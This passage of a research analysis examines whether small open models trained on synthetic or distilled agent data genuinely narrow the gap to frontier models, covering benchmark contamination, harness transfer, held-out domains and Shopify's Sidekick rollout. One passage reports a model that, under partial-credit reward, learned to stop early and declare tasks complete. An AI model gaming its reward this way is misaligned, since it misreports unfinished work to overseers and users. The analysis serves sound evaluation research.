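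An effective block on access would provide a second test. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback for some companies, with independent ones hit hardest. Suppose the lag then grew from three months to six for companies that had relied on distillation, and from five to six for those that hadn't. The block would account for about two of the first group's three extra months, if both groups' lags would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This estimate would be rough because there are only a few major releases a year.

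Nobody has published either result. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures from the agencies and Anthropic do not quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector, and SCSP concedes that benchmark data alone can't separate the effects of distillation from home-grown progress. The published evidence supports calling distillation one factor but doesn't establish that it is the main one.

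## Checking that a narrowed gap is real

When a small model's score rises after training, the model may have become better at agentic work in general, or only at tasks very like the benchmark's. The longer lags on private benchmarks, described earlier, suggest that the narrower improvement is common enough to matter. A reader can start to check for it by comparing the training data with the benchmark. Later checks need new runs, and the last one needs real users.

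### Copied tasks and familiar domains

Test items can get into training data by accident. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, lists three routes: web pages that quote the items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include test sets. The developers searched their training data for runs of eight words or word fragments that also occur in a benchmark, and removed the documents that matched. No more than 0.026% of the documents in any part of the data matched.

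A search like this can't find a reworded copy. A test customer might say "change my Friday flight to Saturday and charge the fee to my card", while a practice customer says "I need to fly a day later than booked, so Saturday, and you can bill the card on file". The tasks are the same, but they share no run of eight words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained models on reworded copies of test items. Scores rose on the benchmark's other items too, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that covered similar subjects but were not copies gave no such gain. Holding back part of a benchmark is therefore not enough to reveal the problem.

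A team that finds overlap can remove it and retrain the model. When Zeng and colleagues did this for ToolLoop, their student model's BFCL score fell only from 86.4% to 86.1%, so the overlap they could detect explained almost none of that score.

Other training sets contain new tasks but share the benchmark's whole setting. *APIGen-MT* (Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues, 2025) built practice conversations from τ-bench's own tools, policies and customer data. The conversations used 15 tools that read data and 13 that change it, which together cover all 28 tools that *CAST* (2026) counts in the benchmark's two domains. Models wrote and reviewed the new tasks, and GPT-4o played the agent. The main text of *APIGen-MT* describes many checks that a task is correct, but none that it differs from the benchmark's tasks.

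The resulting 32-billion-parameter student solved 54.6% of τ-bench, compared with 24.7% for the released Qwen2.5-32B and 52.9% for GPT-4o. If an airline wants an agent for its own service desk, practice with its own tools and policy is the right training, and the score is a fair guide to how the agent would do there, but a poor guide to how it would do at a phone company. Copying test items into the training data is worse, because it makes the score unreliable even for the airline, whose customers will have different problems from those in the test.

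Xu and colleagues measured how much the APIGen-MT data help outside the setting they were made for. Training Qwen3-32B on the APIGen-MT data alone raised its score from 21.0% to 36.0% on τ²-bench's airline tasks, but only from 28.4% to 29.5% on BFCL's multi-turn conversations. When trained instead on Xu and colleagues' own GEM data, which contain nothing from τ-bench's domains, the model scored 35.5% on the airline tasks and 44.9% on the BFCL conversations.

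APIGen-MT's 8-billion-parameter student scored 69% on those BFCL conversations, the best result in the earlier comparison of teachers, but much of that score probably came from other training data. Prabhakar and colleagues had also trained the student on function-calling data and other agent data. Qwen3-8B, trained on the APIGen-MT conversations alone, scored 21.0% in Xu and colleagues' test, although the two students started from different models.

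The overlap carried over into later datasets. Li, Inan and colleagues generated Simia's data from seed examples in APIGen-MT. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a model trained on Simia's data alongside their own in *Trajectory2Gym*, with one attempt per task.

| Qwen3-8B | τ² airline | τ² retail | τ² telecom | BFCL multi-turn, basic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 10.0% | 45.0% | 20.0% | 36.0% |
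| Trained on Simia's data | 50.0% | 62.5% | 15.0% | 1.0% |
| Trained on Trajectory2Gym's data | 50.0% | 77.5% | 95.0% | 68.0% |

Simia's student improved only in the two domains it had practised. The drop in telecom is just two tasks out of 40, but the drop on BFCL is far too large to be chance. Format may explain part of the BFCL drop. The student also scored zero on items that need several calls at once, where the released model scored 94%, so the student may have learned to make one call at a time.

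Trajectory2Gym's student model improved on every benchmark in the table, but Hu and colleagues drew its training data from the training portion of each one, including BFCL. The table therefore can't show how the model would do on an unfamiliar benchmark. Their largest student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, rose from 28.3% to 84.2% on τ²-bench, almost level with the published scores of GPT-5.2 (84.8%) and Claude Opus 4.5 (85.3%). That gain is remarkable, but the comparison is between a model specialized for this benchmark and two general-purpose models.

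The training and test tasks may also overlap more than they appear to. For the older τ-bench, Hu and colleagues trained on new conversations about the same 50 airline tasks they tested on, and they label that result accordingly. τ²-bench also has 50 airline tasks. If these are revised versions of the old ones, the training also covered the 20 airline tasks in the τ²-bench test.

The simplest check is to test in a domain that the training left out, as Toloka did with its cargo desk. τ-trait, an extension of τ-bench that *CAST* describes, adds more varied customers and two small domains, telecom (18 tasks) and telehealth (20 tasks). Many teams still train and test within one domain. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) uses 80 training tasks and 24 test tasks from τ²-bench's retail domain, so each test task is worth more than four percentage points of the score.

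### The same gain in another harness

A student learns from its teacher's trajectories how a particular harness words its tools and formats their replies, and it can be sensitive to changes in these details. Shopify, which makes software for online shops, had training data that called one tool `flow_app_agent_task_search`, while its live system called it `task_search`. Using the same name in both improved accuracy, and so did listing the tools in the same order.

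Wu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team developed Terminal-Universe, a method that turns old recordings into new training tasks. Their work provides the best published test of whether a gain holds when the harness changes.

1. Software replays the file operations in a recorded trajectory and restores each file to its state before the agent changed it.
2. A model adds missing files without solving the task. This raised the share of command-line workspaces with enough context to work in from 40% to 94%.
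3. The model writes new tasks for each workspace. Some require work across two code projects, and others continue with follow-up requests from a simulated user.
4. Qwen3.7-Max, a stronger model from Alibaba, attempts the tasks in Claude Code. For single requests, the team keeps only attempts that pass every test. Longer sessions may include failures that the model later repaired.

The team trained Qwen3.5-27B on the 31,977 resulting trajectories and, for comparison, on several other sets. They then tested it on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in two harnesses.

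| Training data | Claude Code | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 46.2% |
| The old trajectories as recorded | 33.0% | 40.3% |
| The old tasks, solved again by Qwen3.7-Max | 51.3% | 52.9% |
| Old code-repair tasks, solved again | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| The new tasks | 58.2% | 58.1% |

The new tasks added 10.4 points in Claude Code and 11.9 in Terminus 2. Because the teacher worked in Claude Code, a student that had mainly learned that harness's conventions should have gained more in Claude Code. It gained about the same in both, so most of what it learned doesn't seem to depend on the harness. But two harnesses are a small sample, and neither is as awkward as Goose was for Qwen3.8-27B.

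Training the model to copy the old trajectories lowered its score by 14.8 points in the Claude Code harness and 5.9 in Terminus 2. A team that tested only in Terminus 2 would have missed the larger drop. Training on a stronger teacher's solutions to the same tasks improved the model instead, so the problem was the old trajectories, not the tasks.

Wu and colleagues also used EvoCode-Bench v2, which has 26 coding tasks. Each task is a series of 5 to 15 requests in one workspace, and later requests build on earlier ones. The main measure, MT@4, is the share of a task's requests that a model satisfies before its first failure, taken from the best of four runs. If a model satisfies 0, 1, 2 and 3 requests before failing in four runs of a ten-request task, it scores 30% on that task.

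Training raised Qwen3.5-27B from 6.3% to 20.1%, closing about 41% of the gap to its teacher, Qwen3.7-Max, which scored 39.8%. That is almost the same share as on Terminal-Bench 2.1. A version trained only on single requests in single workspaces scored 18.4%, so most of the gain didn't depend on practice with follow-up requests, and the skill carried over to longer tasks.

Four earlier terminal-trained models, including Nemotron-Terminal, scored 0.0% on MT@4. They passed 12 to 20% of the individual checks, compared with 68% for Qwen3.5-27B before training. The comparison is too uneven to show that their Terminal-Bench gains weren't real. All four started from older models, and Wu and colleagues don't give those models' scores before terminal training. Three of the four ran with 33,000 to 41,000 tokens of context, while Qwen3.5-27B had 262,000. The team's own training sessions with follow-up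 requests have a median length of 126,000 tokens, so the three models probably had to work from summaries much of the time.

### Tasks the model has not practised

In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) deliberately left whole domains out of training. They started with TMax, a public collection of about 15,000 synthetic terminal tasks, and found that more than 60% had at least one fault, such as tests too weak to catch a wrong solution. They kept about 3,500 tasks and divided them into eight domains. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 78,000 trajectories covering many skills, then used reinforcement learning on all eight domains or on fewer. The table gives results on tasks held back from training.

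| Domain | Before reinforcement learning | After practice in debugging and systems only | After practice in all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 43.5% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| Systems | 26.2% | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Building software | 34.4% | 45.9% | 42.6% |
| Data | 29.2% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| Graphs | 28.1% | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| Numerical work | 45.5% | 57.6% | 69.7% |
| Security | 21.9% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
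| Text | 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| All tasks | 32.3% | 49.2% | 53.9% |

Training on about 800 tasks from two domains gave nearly four fifths of the overall gain from training on all eight. Scores rose by an average of 17 points in the six domains left out, compared with 14 in the two used for training, so the skills carried over to new subjects. But all these tasks come from the same synthetic collection, so they share a style of instruction and test.

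The public benchmarks are a harder test of transfer, and the gains there were smaller. Reinforcement learning on the full set raised the model's average on four terminal benchmarks from 12.5% to 19.4%. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 6.4% to 9.7%, or about three more tasks solved.

Yao, Pang and colleagues suggest that imitation teaches individual skills, such as writing a search command, while reinforcement learning teaches habits that work in any domain, such as giving up on an approach that keeps failing. They tested how well habits and skills each predict whether a recorded attempt succeeded. Given one successful and one failed attempt, a predictor based on 12 habits ranked the successful one higher 74% of the time, compared with about 55% for a predictor based on the skills that appeared in the attempt and 50% for random guessing.

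A habit that predicts success doesn't necessarily cause it. The team rewarded the model for checking its work before finishing, which was one of the best predictors of success. The model then checked more often but solved no more tasks. Penalising repeated commands, however, raised the average score.

In one of their earlier experiments, practice made the model worse at everything else. The model had learned by imitation from a narrow set of examples and then practised on unfiltered tasks, with partial credit for each attempt:

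$$R = 0.5 \times \text{share of tests passed} + 0.5 \times [\text{all tests passed}]$$

An attempt that passed eight of ten tests earned 0.4, so the model could earn steady reward without finishing any task. During training, its scores rose on held-out tasks of the same kind but fell on outside benchmarks. Yao, Pang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the model stopping early and declaring the task complete. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data would have shown only the improvement. When the researchers started from a model that had been trained to imitate a broader set of examples, scores on the outside benchmarks rose.

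### Training compared with waiting

A gain can pass all these checks and still be smaller than the gain from switching to a newer open-weight model. The best version of Qwen3-32B that Wu and colleagues list scores 33.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, after training on about 6,000 examples from a method called CLI-Universe. The newer, smaller Qwen3.5-27B scores 41.6% in their test without any further training. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* reports 41.2% for the same model in a different set-up, so its score is unlikely to be due to chance.

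Qwen3-32B came out in April 2025 and scored 3.4% as released. Training on synthetic data added up to 30 points, while switching to a model released about ten months later added 38. At that pace, newer models would gain 30 points in roughly eight months. But the CLI-Universe result appeared in June 2026, when the Qwen3.5 models were already available.

None of this shows that synthetic data is useless, because Qwen3.5's own score may owe a lot to it. Yao, Pang and colleagues note that the developers of leading terminal agents have disclosed little about how they design their training environments. Alibaba's Qwen team published one such method in Terminal-Universe, but that paper explains how to improve Qwen3.5-27B after release and doesn't describe what went into the model before then. If Alibaba used similar data to train Qwen3.5, the comparison is between an outside team's synthetic data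 and Alibaba's own, along with whatever else changed between the two models.

Terminal-Universe provides a better test, showing that the same kind of data still helps the newer model. Its 58.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is roughly level with Qwen3.6-27B without added training, after adjusting for differences between the two teams' tests. Shi and colleagues measured Qwen3.6-27B at 53.9%, but their score for the original Qwen3.5-27B was 5.4 points lower than Terminal-Universe's. Subtracting those points from 58.1% leaves about 52.7%. On this rough estimate, one of the largest published gains for a recent small model was about the same as the improvement from one release to the next.

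A team that can repeat its training on synthetic data within weeks of each new open-weight release stays ahead of the unmodified models. If the training takes a year, the resulting model may be worse than the unmodified models available by then. When a paper presents a trained model as evidence that the gap has narrowed, the fair comparison is therefore with the best unmodified model of similar size available when the paper is published.

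### What merchants did with Shopify's agent

Shopify's assistant, Sidekick, turns a merchant's request into an automated workflow, such as one that tags large orders for review. The company wanted to replace an agent built on a proprietary model with its own version of Qwen3-32B. It had no recorded conversations to train on, so its engineers worked backwards from workflows that merchants had built by hand. For each workflow, a stronger model wrote a request that could have led to it, and the engineers constructed the tool calls an ideal agent would have made.

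They also had the model write workflows in Python, which it was already good at, instead of Shopify's own format. Software then converted the Python to Shopify's format. With the same training data, this raised the share of workflows that did what the request asked by 13 percentage points.

The trained model matched the existing agent on a benchmark of 300 handwritten examples. But when Shopify gave it 1% of live traffic, merchants switched on the workflows it produced at a rate 35% lower than the existing agent's.

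The engineers had written the benchmark to cover what they expected merchants to ask. Merchants also wanted to edit existing workflows, set up emails, connect other companies' software, or ask questions about the product. The training data had never covered editing. Email workflows accounted for 25% of the failures, and unfamiliar kinds of conditions for another 16%. A test on other synthetic requests might have missed these gaps, because the same people's expectations would have shaped both the training data and the test.

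The activation rate is a noisy measure because a merchant may leave a good workflow switched off, or activate a faulty one without noticing the fault. So Shopify built a model-based judge, adjusted it until its scores agreed with people's ratings of hundreds of conversations, and used it to find weak spots. Its engineers added examples to address those weak spots and began retraining every week on conversations that the judge rated highly.

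Shopify reports that the repairs closed the gap within two weeks. The trained model now handles most of the traffic, runs 2.2 times faster than the old agent and costs 68% less. However, Shopify gives no activation rate after the repairs, and its chart of later progress uses the judge's scores. Since the judge also selects the training conversations, training steers the model toward whatever the judge scores highly, and some of that progress may not benefit merchants. Shopify still monitors the activation rate as a safeguard, and publishing it for both agents after the repairs would show whether the gap has closed.
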